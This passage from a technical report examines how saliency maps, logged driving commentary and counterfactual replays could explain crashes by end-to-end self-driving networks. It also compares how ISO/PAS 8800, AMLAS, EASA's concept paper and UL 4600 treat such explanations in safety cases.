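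If an end-to-end network had been driving in Tempe and had logged only camera images and a planned path, the images would show the woman crossing and the path would show that the network did not plan to brake. But the log would look the same whether the network had missed her, treated her as stationary, or expected her to wait. These faults might each need a different fix, and three kinds of explanation could help distinguish them.

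| Tool | What it can establish | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of the crash frames | Which parts of the image influenced the planned path, if the method is faithful | The exact weights and images, and the method's error rates on this network |
| Commentary logged at the time | What the model wrote before the crash | A time-stamped record of the text, and tests of whether the text affects the path |
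| Replay with one element changed | Whether that element affected the planned path | The exact weights, every input and stored state, and software that reproduces the original path |

Heatmaps are least useful when the car failed to react, which is the most important case. If the car failed to react to a pedestrian, the map is nearly blank where she stands, so it can't show whether the network failed to detect her or detected her and predicted that she would wait. A map of a single frame also can't reveal a fault in how the software used earlier frames, as in Uber's 2018 crash.

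The model writes its commentary before anyone knows there will be a crash, so nobody can choose it afterwards. The car has to log it at the time, because a model that samples its words may write something else when an investigator reruns it. If the model wrote "keep speed since the road is clear" one second before impact, that would be a strong lead suggesting that it had not detected the woman. But the investigator would still have to test whether this model's text influences its driving.

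Atakishiyev and colleagues propose a log that pairs each action with an explanation. They apply it to the "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone and nobody sees it. In a survey they cite, 97% of 296 people expected the car's software to be aware that it had hit someone. They argue that only an accurate log of actions and explanations would help investigators find the main cause.

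That goes too far, since the Tempe and San Francisco logs helped establish causes without such explanations. For an end-to-end network, paired explanations would be a useful addition to a log, but if storage is limited, it makes more sense to keep the images and a record of the network version. An investigator can use those to compute and check explanations later, but can't recover lost images from a stored explanation.

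### Replaying a crash with one thing changed

Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce an example in which erasing a pedestrian from a scene changes a driving model's output from "Stop" to "Go". This identifies the pedestrian as the reason for stopping. After a crash in which the car did not brake, erasing the pedestrian would probably not change the output, so the investigator has to look for a change that would have made the car brake.

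In an invented example, a car driven by an end-to-end network hits a woman pushing a bicycle. The investigator first replays the original images to check that the network reproduces the logged path. The network samples its paths at random, so the investigator runs it 200 times with different random numbers, and it fails to brake in time in 194 runs. When the investigator edits the bicycle out of every frame, the network fails in only 30 runs. As a control, the investigator instead erases a litter bin of similar size, and the network fails in 193 runs, so the editing itself does not make it brake.

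Let p₁ be the failure rate with the bicycle and p₀ the rate without it. If the edit is realistic and only the random numbers vary between runs, the probability that the car would have braked in time without the bicycle, given that it failed with it, is at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.97 − 0.15) / 0.97 ≈ 0.85

This is much closer than a heatmap's scores to what an investigator wants to know, but it doesn't explain why the bicycle mattered. The network might have treated the woman as a cyclist, or the bicycle might have hidden her legs. Replacing the bicycle with a pushchair that hides the same area would help distinguish these possibilities. Other changes, such as better lighting, might also have prevented the crash, and the replay doesn't determine which cause matters most.

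Replay also works only until the network's plan first differs from the original one. If the network now plans to brake, the car would be further back than the real car was, and the recorded images would no longer match its position. The investigator can use the recording up to that point and then calculate the stopping distance, as Exponent did for Cruise. Simulating what happens after that requires rebuilding the scene in a simulator, whose images may be unfamiliar to the network.

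The replay also has to use the network that was driving when the crash happened. If the developer has updated the software and kept only the new weights, the investigator can find out, as Uber did, whether the new version would have crashed, but not why the old one did.

### What cars have to record

*AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* (Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, 2024) describes recording rules that fall well short of what any of these tools needs. Under UN Regulations 157 and 160, an event data recorder stores values such as speed, braking, steering and airbag deployment around a crash, and vehicles with automated lane keeping also need a data storage system that records whether the person or the system was in control. Pattinson and colleagues note that UK law does not require manufacturers to store video, which a heatmap or a replay would need.

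A voluntary standard from the engineering body IEEE goes much further. As Pattinson and colleagues describe it, the car should log its main inputs and outputs with time stamps and periodically save all the network's weights, so that investigators can rebuild the network. For a model with 34 billion parameters, each copy would take about 68 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the weights change only with software updates, the car could instead record a version number and a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, while the developer keeps a copy of every release. Investigators could then use the fingerprint to confirm that the developer's copy matches the weights in the car.

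In the United States, Cruise had to report its crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, but reporting a crash is different from recording the data needed to explain it. The six recommendations the NTSB made after the Tempe crash cover safety self-assessments, testing permits and Uber's safety management, and none requires cars to record particular data.

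Investigators therefore depended on what the companies had recorded and handed over. Exponent states that it can't guarantee the accuracy or completeness of Cruise's material. Cruise also showed journalists a video that stopped just before its car hit the pedestrian. A developer could be just as selective about which crash frames to use for a heatmap, so an investigator needs the whole recording, including the period after the impact.

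### Whether one crash needs only a local explanation

The objection that an explanation of one scene can't support a claim about the whole operational design domain doesn't seem to apply to crash investigations. An investigator who wants to know why a car hit a woman in Tempe needs an explanation of those few seconds, whether or not it holds on other roads.

This is right about the cause of the crash. But the problem of faithfulness remains, and it may be worse than in a safety case, because crashes often involve unusual scenes, where a method that works well in ordinary traffic may not work. Suppose that in ordinary scenes, sensible maps appear for 90% of sound networks and 5% of faulty ones, a likelihood ratio of 18. If darkness raises the figure for faulty networks to 15%, the ratio falls to 6, and more maps of the same few seconds would add little evidence.

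Preventing a repeat also requires more than a local explanation. The Tesla in Mountain View had steered towards the same spot 24 days earlier and corrected itself, so an explanation of the fatal drive alone would leave out how the two drives differed. Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, which affects every object the car tracks. A developer has to test such a change in many scenes to show that it makes the car safer, just as for a safety case.

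### Explanations in court

Courts may not need to know why a network acted as it did. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard of safety at least equal to that of "a careful and competent human driver". Pattinson and colleagues point out that this standard concerns the vehicle's performance, so examining its design is arguably unnecessary. Video of a car driving at a visible pedestrian could be enough to show that it did not meet the standard. The reasons for the car's behaviour matter more when the parties dispute who was at fault.

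Pattinson and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a self-driving car hits a bollard near roadworks in the rain, and the insurer blames the user for 80% of the accident. The manufacturer might produce a post-hoc explanation that rain delayed detection of the roadworks. If the system is unique, the manufacturer's engineers may be the only people who can interpret it, and the injured person may not be able to afford an expert to challenge them.

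Post-hoc explanations have been compared to hearsay because they are estimates and do not come from direct knowledge of what the system did. The comparison fits logged commentary better than heatmaps. Nobody can cross-examine a model about a sentence it generated before a crash, but an opposing expert with the weights and images can recompute a heatmap or replay the scene. Courts could reasonably give little weight to an explanation if the developer refuses to provide the material needed to check it.

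The standard of proof makes weak explanations more dangerous in court. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. If the other evidence leaves a judge at exactly 50%, a saliency map with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the probability to 60%, which is enough for the claim to succeed. Even the best of three maps, with a ratio of 1.07, would be enough if the judge weighed it correctly. A judge who doesn't know how often the method is wrong could easily give either map far more weight. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a jury took that to mean 95%, it would need a ratio of 19 to get there from 50%.

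A further difficulty is that English courts presume a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Pattinson and colleagues cite the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software made it look as if people running local branches had been negligent or fraudulent. Even when the presumption is correct, it doesn't show that a saliency map is accurate, because the program that draws the map can work as intended and still highlight a pedestrian whom the driving network ignored.

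## What ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS and EASA ask for

Before releasing a learned driving system, the developer has to decide whether to include a saliency map in the safety case. Three documents offer guidance, though none is legally binding on car makers: ISO/PAS 8800, the University of York's AMLAS, and a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation, and notes, examples and annexes labelled "informative" only clarify. Most of what ISO and the York team have written about explanations is in notes, examples and an informative annex.

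### ISO/PAS 8800: an argument for each project

ISO sells ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), for 227 Swiss francs and makes only the contents list and introduction free, so public accounts of its clauses come from people who have worked with the full text. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British Standards Institution, lists many of the requirements and applies them to a stop-sign detector. Priyadershi et al. interpret the clauses that bear on explanations.

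In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO explains that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for it to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Instead, it gives principles for a "project-specific assurance argument", and the developer chooses the evidence and has to defend the choice. The contents list includes subclauses on categories of evidence, on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and on evaluating the finished argument. An annex gives an example of an argument, but ISO labels it informative, which means it isn't a requirement.

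Explainability appears in Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety-related properties of AI systems. Priyadershi et al. write that ISO "codifies" explainability as one of these properties, which is a strong word for an annex that ISO labels informative. ISO's website says the properties "can be used to construct a convincing safety assurance claim", which permits their use without requiring it.

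*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO also recommends deriving AI safety requirements from these properties, along with other inputs such as the definition of the input space and weaknesses found in operation. According to Ansys, a simulation-software company, developers consider whether properties such as robustness and explainability apply. A developer could therefore decide that explainability doesn't apply to a braking network, but would have to justify the resulting set of requirements as a whole.

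Hawkins's example shows what a safety argument can look like without explanations. The detector must find stop signs in 95% of frames when the car is within 80 metres of one, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. Hawkins combines these requirements and a limit on false detections into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The detector must also reach that score across four levels of rain, four of fog, four glare settings, three light levels, three degrees of obscuration and three of damage to the sign. These conditions give 1,728 combinations, and the training and test images must include every one that can occur.

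The evidence for the example stop-sign detector consists of checks on about 52,000 images, a log of development decisions, and tests on separate images that include difficult cases such as fog with a partly hidden sign. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The written account cites no heatmap or other explanation. This absence is only weak evidence about ISO's intentions, because Hawkins notes that the example does not cover every requirement. Testers can also compare a stop-sign detector's output with a correct answer in every frame, but a correct answer is harder to define for a planned path.

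Two of the requirements Hawkins lists leave room for explanations. Verification has to provide confidence in "the absence of unintended functionality and properties", and braking for painted stripes would be an unintended property. A developer could offer heatmaps as evidence that the network doesn't brake for them. But every test case also needs criteria for passing and failing, and a heatmap has none until the developer defines which maps count as strange.

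The other place where explanations could be used is in choosing test cases. One method is error guessing, in which engineers use knowledge or experience to guess where the system might fail. A strange explanation map could prompt the guess, and a test could then provide the evidence, in line with the leads-only position.

### A stronger reading of the cause-and-effect clauses

Priyadershi et al. argue that ISO's clauses on safety analysis require more than this. Clause 6.7 describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which causes an error that can spread through the AI system. Clause 13 requires developers to identify these errors, faults and insufficiencies. Priyadershi et al. conclude that an explanation used for this purpose must contain a directed path from cause to effect. A saliency map or a ranked list of features has no such path,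 however accurate it is.

One paper derives 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS, ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, and assesses whether six types of explanation could in principle meet each one. The highest-scoring type is a structural causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and an estimated strength for each arrow. Causal tracing works back from an effect to its causes.

| Type of explanation | Meets | Partly meets | Fails |
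|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual examples | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP (credit shared among inputs) | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Driving commentary | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM (a saliency map) | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To compare the methods at each stage of development, they gave two points for meeting a criterion and one for partly meeting it, then computed

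gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / maximum score

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum score is 8. The structural causal model scored 8 and the best non-causal method, counterfactual examples, scored 3, a gap of 62.5% of the maximum. The gap was 50% for incident investigation and for data management. The causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages.

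The scores depend heavily on how Priyadershi et al. interpret the clauses. They acknowledge that a looser reading of "causal" would favour causal methods less. They scored the methods themselves and propose that outside raters repeat the scoring. ISO lists Bayesian networks, which can represent causes, as one technique for safety analysis, but listing them does not make them mandatory. The contents list also has a subclause on safety analysis "based on the results of testing". Controlled tests, like those for the hidden-legs condition, give evidence of cause and effect without a causal diagram.

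A high score also doesn't mean that an explanation is right. Priyadershi et al. fitted a structural causal model to 1,996 recorded drives with seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog, rain and darkness. At the 1% significance level, the model connected only three of the seven to changes in the planned path, but comparing the paths with and without each disturbance showed an effect for all seven. When they tried to work out from later signals which disturbance had caused a change, they were right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common answer.

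Priyadershi et al. say the open challenge for assurance is checking the content of a causal explanation. Their criteria would exclude a faithful saliency map from some uses but admit a causal diagram with the wrong arrows. They accept that developers can still use the excluded methods for screening, as long as nobody treats the results as the main causal evidence.

The clause in ISO's contents list that comes closest to a validation requirement covers confidence in the software tools that support AI development. A developer could reasonably treat a saliency program as such a tool, and would then need evidence that the program calculates correctly, but not that its maps are faithful.

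ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to the stage "to be revised" in February 2026 and may settle some of these questions in the next edition. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) names explainability as a recurring challenge in assuring AI-based systems and describes ISO/PAS 8800 as a set of process guidelines.

### AMLAS: tests or proofs for every requirement

AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a template of claims and evidence that the developer fills in. Hawkins and colleagues mark what is compulsory with "shall" and state that notes and examples are only for clarification.

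Interpretability first appears in a note on safety requirements. Performance and robustness requirements are compulsory, but interpretability is a "soft constraint" that may matter for acceptance, especially when people work with the system. A developer who makes it a safety requirement has to link it clearly to safety outcomes. For a driverless car, the developer might argue that clear explanations would help investigators find the cause of a crash sooner, so engineers could correct the fault before another car repeated it.

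The corresponding argument pattern has full branches for performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues allow other branches, including one for interpretability, but leave them for the developer to write. Ward and Habli's template for interpretability arguments could supply that branch, and Habli also co-wrote AMLAS.

Interpretability comes up again when the developer chooses a type of model. One suggestion is to consider decision trees for medical data with few inputs, because clinicians can follow them. Another is to use deep neural networks for images from a vehicle's camera. The developer has to record the reasons for the choice but does not have to show that no interpretable model would perform as well, which Rudin would require. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the method, treats interpretability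 as one of several practical design considerations. The developer should show that pursuing it does not make the safety requirements harder to satisfy.

At the verification stage, every safety requirement needs at least one verification activity. Hawkins and colleagues describe two kinds: testing on data the developers have not seen, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that the network has a stated property. Their pattern lets developers add other approaches, provided the safety case includes an argument and evidence for them. A developer could add a heatmap this way, alongside a test. Paterson and colleagues' version of the pattern has branches only for tests and proofs.

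The requirements for proofs suggest how much justification a heatmap would need. A developer who relies on a proof has to justify that the proven property represents the safety requirement and that the mathematical model represents the network. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. The proof is mathematically certain, but it shows little about how the network performs in rain. A heatmap has the same gap between its result and the safety requirement, and its result is less certain.

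In one note, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that, for properties such as interpretability, the developer may need to generate explanations and have experts evaluate them. Their example is a system that divides an eye scan into labelled regions before diagnosing disease. The developer could show clinicians the labelled scan without the diagnosis to check whether they can interpret it.

That is a sensible test for a labelled scan, because the scan is a step in the system's own calculation, like the object classifications in Uber's log. But experts can find a saliency map easy to interpret even when it is unfaithful, so the test would be a poor one for saliency maps.

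At the deployment stage, the system "shall" monitor the model's outputs and internal states during operation to identify erroneous behaviour, a requirement that could favour probes. A developer could meet part of it with a probe that raises an alarm when the network's activations resemble those that preceded earlier failures, without claiming that the probe explains anything. The 2025 account of this stage focuses on how the component performs in use and on the assumptions behind its deployment.

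AMLAS gives little guidance on driving commentary. Paterson and colleagues focus mainly on conventional networks, such as image classifiers trained on labelled examples, rather than generative models such as large language models. They leave reinforcement learning and newer approaches to autonomous decision-making for future work. Alpamayo 1.5 is well outside that focus because it writes text and was trained partly with reinforcement learning. A developer could still apply AMLAS's six stages to it, but would have to write the parts of the argument about the text without a template.

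### EASA: explanations for engineers and for users

The second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper*, published in 2024, covers machine learning in aviation. EASA has no authority over cars, and it describes the paper as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance. The paper is still useful to road-vehicle engineers because it comes from an authority that has to approve such systems, and some of its use cases are close to driving. One is a camera-based system that guides a landing aircraft, and another, developed with Boeing, taxis an aircraft automatically. The paper also sets objectives according to who needs an explanation, in far more detail than AMLAS does.

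The paper sorts systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work in a team with them, and Level 3 systems act under remote human supervision or with no user involved. The second issue provides guidance for Levels 1 and 2. EASA will not initially accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft items. If car makers used the same scale, a network that steers and brakes without supervision would probably be at one of those levels. EASA's present terms rule out approval for the closest aviation equivalent of an end-to-end driverless car, with or without explanations.

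EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would not meet this definition because it would not be reliable. EASA distinguishes development and post-operational explainability, which serves engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, from operational explainability, which serves the people using the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

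For development, EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability. Learning assurance is the planned work by which a developer finds and corrects errors in the learning process and shows that the component meets its requirements on new data. EASA calls explainability "impractical" without the resulting confidence in performance. A developer therefore can't use a good explanation to make up for poor testing. EASA also acknowledges that learning assurance may not make a neural network transparent enough, so explanations still have a supporting role.

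The first three objectives are easy to apply to the pedestrian crossing. Under EXP-01, the developer lists the people other than users who need explanations, with their roles and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, the developer describes what these people need from the explanations. EASA suggests that explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help to detect remaining bias, and help to show that there are no unintended behaviours. At the crossing, an authority might need to know that the car does not brake for stripes alone. Under EXP-03, the developer identifies and documents methods that meet these needs.

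EASA's examples of explanation methods include saliency maps for a single output and, for the network as a whole, finding the inputs that most strongly activate parts of it. EASA calls the list illustrative and expects it to change with research. EXP-03 asks for methods that satisfy the need for explanation, so a method that gives the same map for any network should not qualify. But EASA does not specify how to show that a method works, so a developer could easily document a popular method without evidence that it works.

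EASA's EXP-04 objective is more exact about confidence and requires the system to indicate a confidence level for its output, based on actual measurements or a quantified level of uncertainty. An ensemble of networks would suit this objective better than commentary does, because Alpamayo-R1's confidence changed little when its images were corrupted.

Under the paper, EXP-03 applies again if the developer changes the installation, application or development environment of an approved system. EASA expects no change if the developer only moves the network to different computing hardware. That seems too generous, because Paterson and colleagues describe how moving a network to a vehicle's computer can mean storing its weights at lower precision, and they would rerun the verification there. A saliency map can change with the weights too, so the developer should recompute at least a sample of maps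 on the version in the car.

### Valid explanations, and systems without users

Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover operational explainability. A pilot may have only seconds to judge whether to follow a recommendation, so the form, detail and timing of the explanation all affect safety. EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that the explanation given to the user is valid, which is the clearest requirement in any of the three documents for a developer to validate an explanation.

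Explanations for users have little application to a driverless car. EASA states that fully autonomous systems don't need them because no user is there to act on them, and a robotaxi passenger is in a similar position. However, EASA expects development and post-operational explainability at all three of its AI levels, so engineers, authorities and investigators would still need explanations of the system.

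The explicit validity objective therefore no longer applies to the systems whose remaining readers depend most on the file. A pilot can sometimes compare an explanation with the view from the cockpit, but an official who receives a heatmap months later can only compare it with what a sensible network ought to do. A car developer who borrows from EASA would do well to also apply EXP-17 to the explanations given to assessors.

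EASA has since put forward a third issue of the paper and a formal rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07. Citations of an objective should give the issue as well as the number, because numbering and wording can change between issues.

### The same heatmaps under each document

Suppose the developer of the car in the braking example wants to cite 300 heatmaps as evidence that the car yields to pedestrians. The table shows how the three documents would affect that plan.

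| | ISO/PAS 8800 | AMLAS | EASA concept paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer leave explanations out? | Apparently yes, with a justified set of requirements | Yes, unless interpretability is a safety requirement | No, some explanations are expected at every level |
| Can heatmaps alone support the claim? | No public account suggests so | No, the claim needs a test or a proof | No, learning assurance comes first |
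| Does the developer have to validate them? | No specific test in the public accounts | Yes, with an argument and evidence for the added approach | Explicitly for users' explanations; for engineers', the method has to satisfy the stated need |

The same people contributed to the ISO and York documents, so the agreement between the two is weaker support than it looks. Hawkins, who led the work on AMLAS, also wrote the worked example for ISO/PAS 8800 and sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's. Paterson and colleagues list the draft of ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS supported. EASA's paper comes from an aviation regulator, and it also puts performance evidence before explanations.

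The documents give developers little reason to compute heatmaps. A developer who follows AMLAS and cites only tests has less to argue than one who adds heatmaps and then has to defend the method. EASA's approach reduces the incentive to cite only tests, because it requires developers to document a need for explanations and a method for meeting it.

A developer who chooses to cite the maps could use the validation record proposed for saliency methods, with error rates from networks that have a planted shortcut, as the argument and evidence that AMLAS requires for an additional approach. The developer could also use the record to show that a method satisfies EXP-03. Neither AMLAS nor EASA sets a maximum error rate, so the developer would have to propose one and the assessor would have to decide whether it was low enough.

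## How UL 4600 safety cases and their assessors treat explanations

UL 4600 sets out what the safety case for a driverless car must cover and how to assess it. UL (2023) published the current edition, the third, in March of that year. An assessor would have to decide whether a heatmap method's error rate is low enough.

### Topics, not techniques

Each clause of UL 4600 is a requirement followed by a list of prompt elements, which are topics the developer has to consider. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, warns in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it".

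A developer can deal with a difficult prompt by excluding the condition from the ODD, but then has to argue that the exclusion is safe. In one of UL's examples, a developer excludes unpaved roads without lane markings, arguing that maps will keep the car off them and that the company will quickly identify roads that are temporarily unmarked during repaving. Similarly, a developer whose network turned out to brake for painted stripes could exclude unpainted crossings, but would have to show how it would find out that a road crew had resurfaced a crossing the night before.

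UL's scope statement covers several things that could go wrong with a heatmap. The right-hand column applies them to the crossing.

| Topic in UL's scope | What it would mean for a heatmap |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including training, test and other validation data | How the developer chose the frames, and which maps are missing |
| Inaccurate simulation models | Whether maps of simulated streets hold for real ones |
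| Defects in tools, and tool qualification | Whether the saliency program calculates correctly |
| Updates and upgrades | Whether the maps come from the released version |

The scope statement does not mention saliency maps, probes, commentary or explainability, even among the topics that UL excludes. It is only a summary, so the clauses could still contain a prompt about them. UL calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add their own prompts. This matters for VLAs because the third edition predates Alpamayo-R1 and the other driving models that write out their reasons. A team whose car produces commentary should add a prompt about false commentary.

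UL 4600 also gives the developer a lot of freedom over the top-level claim. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen quote the standard's definition of "safe" as an acceptable remaining risk "as defined by the *safety case*", so the developer decides what counts as acceptable and has to defend that choice. The standard also highly recommends adding up the risks for the whole vehicle, and a heatmap can't go into that sum directly the way a measured failure rate can.

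### Who judges the technical content

Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, describes its assessment process in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide last updated in 2021. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case. The independent assessor, who can work for the same company, mainly audits the safety case's "completeness and traceability".

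This arrangement doesn't suit heatmaps well. An independent assessor could confirm that the safety case names the saliency method, the software version and the claim that each heatmap supports. But judging whether a heatmap is faithful is a technical task, and the people responsible for it come from the team that wants to cite the heatmap. A conscientious independent assessor might compute new heatmaps or ask for the method's error rates, but that goes beyond an audit of completeness and traceability.

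The arrangement also keeps most safety cases private. Koopman explains that developers don't have to disclose technical information to the public or any third party. The assessment report covers how far the developer has met the standard's requirements, but not what the safety case contains. A published conformance report would therefore not show whether the developer had cited a heatmap.

### Koopman on legibility

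Koopman has long regarded the opacity of learned driving software as a safety problem. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, he and Wagner call such software brittle and say it lacks "legibility". One remedy they list is a run-time safety monitor written as conventional high-integrity software, which engineers can check without understanding the network.

Koopman and Wagner come closer to endorsing explanations in a 2018 conference paper, *Toward a framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*. They argue that "observability points" in a system's architecture can help ensure that vehicles "pass the right tests for the right reason". They doubt that brute-force road testing is viable, and don't think simulation and edge cases would be enough for full-scale deployment without a more careful analysis of the data.

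Supporters of explanations use almost the same phrase, but an observability point is part of the system's design, like the object classifications that the rest of Uber's software used. Koopman and Wagner's argument therefore supports building readable steps into a driving system much more than it supports computing a heatmap afterwards.

Koopman doesn't think the field has solved the problem another way. In a June talk, he said "everyone is struggling with the safety of these devices", referring to AI that acts in the physical world (James 2026).

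### Explanations as warning indicators

UL 4600 also calls for a plan to monitor the safety case. Wagner and Carlan distinguish evidence, which developers mostly collect before an assessment to support a claim, from safety performance indicators, which detect situations where a claim might be false. Lagging indicators count crashes, traffic violations and near hits. Leading indicators, such as the rate of perception failures, can warn earlier and help engineers identify triggering conditions.

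This distinction fits the leads-only position well. A developer could track the share of strange maps in each release, or how often the commentary contradicts the path, without citing either as support for the claim about yielding. Wagner and Carlan would have the developer keep checking a leading indicator's predictions against what happens on the road, which would also test whether the explanations are useful.

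The developer would have to set the threshold carefully. Wagner and Carlan want a system to satisfy every indicator before deployment, and a violation on the road could lead the company to ground its fleet. At the rates in the braking example, 100 independent maps would include about 10 strange ones if the network relies on pedestrians and about 40 if it doesn't. A limit of 25 would distinguish the two cases almost every time, while a limit of zero would ground nearly every sound fleet. Maps from one method are rarely independent, so the developer would need data from earlier releases to set the limit.

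### What developers claim and what they tested

The robotaxi company Motional worked with MIT researchers on CW-Net, which explains a planner's decisions using concepts that people understand. Motional writes that as regulators ask for more transparency, such technology "could transition from research to a requirement". According to MIT, the researchers designed CW-Net so that its explanations reflect the true reasons for the car's behaviour.

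*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) evaluates how well people understand the car, which is narrower than what a regulator would need to know. Motional reports that the driving capability of CW-Net, the paper's model, was within 1% of leading algorithms. A safety driver who understands the car better may well prevent crashes. But UL 4600's scope excludes safety credit for a person who supervises the driving, so that benefit can't support a UL 4600 claim about a driverless car.

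A newsletter article about NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, *Training Cars to Reason*, suggests that an engineer could review the model's reasoning after a mishap, but the test results it reports are about driving. In 75 simulated scenarios, the model had close encounters with other vehicles 11% of the time, compared with 17% for a version trained without the reasoning data. That difference of four or five scenarios doesn't show whether an engineer could find the cause of a mishap from the model's reasoning text. When Manalu and colleagues edited the decision in that text, the model's path moved only slightly, so the text is at best a partial record of why the car acted as it did.

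Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Sequoia Capital that the company can't just add data and hope hallucinations go away. He said it needs an end-to-end design for which it can build a "robust behavioral safety case". The word "behavioral" suggests evidence of what the car does, though one phrase in an interview is weak support for that reading.

Waymo has been more cautious about end-to-end driving. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company tried end-to-end tools and found them lacking on safety. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a system that includes a vision-language model for complex scenes. For safety, Waymo emphasises checks while the car is driving, large-scale simulation, and an automated critic that evaluates the driving. Another part of the system outputs objects and their meanings, which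 could serve as the kind of observability points Koopman and Wagner recommend.

General assurance guidance makes limited use of explanations. The Adelard templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include an appendix on confidence measures for machine learning, one of which is attribution-based confidence. To compute it, a program usually alters the input features according to their attribution scores and counts how often the model's answer stays the same. Testers can compare the resulting number with the model's actual errors, so even someone who would exclude heatmaps as evidence could accept this comparison.

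*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists seven families of evidence, including empirical, expert-driven and "mechanistic" evidence. But it states that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks "are not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms", so it is hard to see what mechanistic evidence a driving company could offer today. Its case study is a government system for evaluating tenders.

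Certification bodies are still working out how to audit machine learning. TÜV AUSTRIA has been developing an audit catalogue for machine learning in general since 2019, covering software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. It says that practical certification schemes for AI in safety-critical uses are scarce.

None of these accounts describes an assessor accepting or rejecting a saliency map, a probe read-out or commentary for a driving system. Developers can keep their safety cases private, so we can infer almost nothing from this absence about whether assessors accept such explanations in practice. Research does little to fill the gap, since Atakishiyev and colleagues found that researchers have generally studied the safety and the explainability of end-to-end driving separately.

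### Commentary in a safety case for SimLingo

There is a public example for a VLA, though it covers a research system in a simulator. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built a safety case for SimLingo, which drives using a camera, follows instructions in ordinary language and writes commentary. (Yu works at York University in Canada, not at the University of York, where AMLAS comes from.)

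They began with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers list what a system does, how each function could fail, and how severe, likely and controllable the resulting hazards are. They listed five functions for SimLingo: processing camera information, reaching the destination, providing commentary, aligning its actions, and rejecting dangerous instructions. They then considered failures in nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.

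The analysis also includes "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car receives a safe instruction. Without these, a car that refused every instruction could look perfectly safe. The analysis led to two argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting adequate ones. Engineers divide each claim into smaller ones until they can attach evidence from the system's documents.

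Yu and colleagues' safety case treats commentary as a function that can fail. They list malfunctions for every function, so false commentary belongs in the hazard analysis. This is sensible because false text made Alpamayo 1.5 hit pedestrians in simulation. Their written argument doesn't cite commentary as evidence for any other claim. They plan to add explainability as a separate objective with its own templates.

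Their wording of the commentary function would also make it weak evidence about driving. They require commentary to be based on the current driving scenario, but they don't require it to match the path. A model could meet that requirement by describing every scene accurately, even if its planner ignored the descriptions.

Suppose a passenger tells a car with a learned driving system to reverse while a child is standing behind it. The model writes "I will not reverse because a child is behind the car" and then reverses. An assessor who accepted that sentence as evidence that the car rejects dangerous instructions would miss the failure. The assessor needs evidence that the car stayed where it was.

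### The crossing claim, written twice

The table gives two arguments that a car yields to pedestrians even where a crossing's paint has worn away. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Resting on a heatmap | Resting on tests that a heatmap prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings in its ODD, including those with worn paint. | The same |
| Argument | The network brakes for people and not for stripes, so it will also yield where the stripes have gone. | The car yields at worn crossings in tests, so they add little to its overall failure rate. |
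| Evidence | 3,000 approaches to painted crossings without a failure; 300 saliency maps with the red patch on the pedestrian | 3,000 approaches to painted crossings and 600 to worn ones, all without a failure; a survey of how common worn crossings are |
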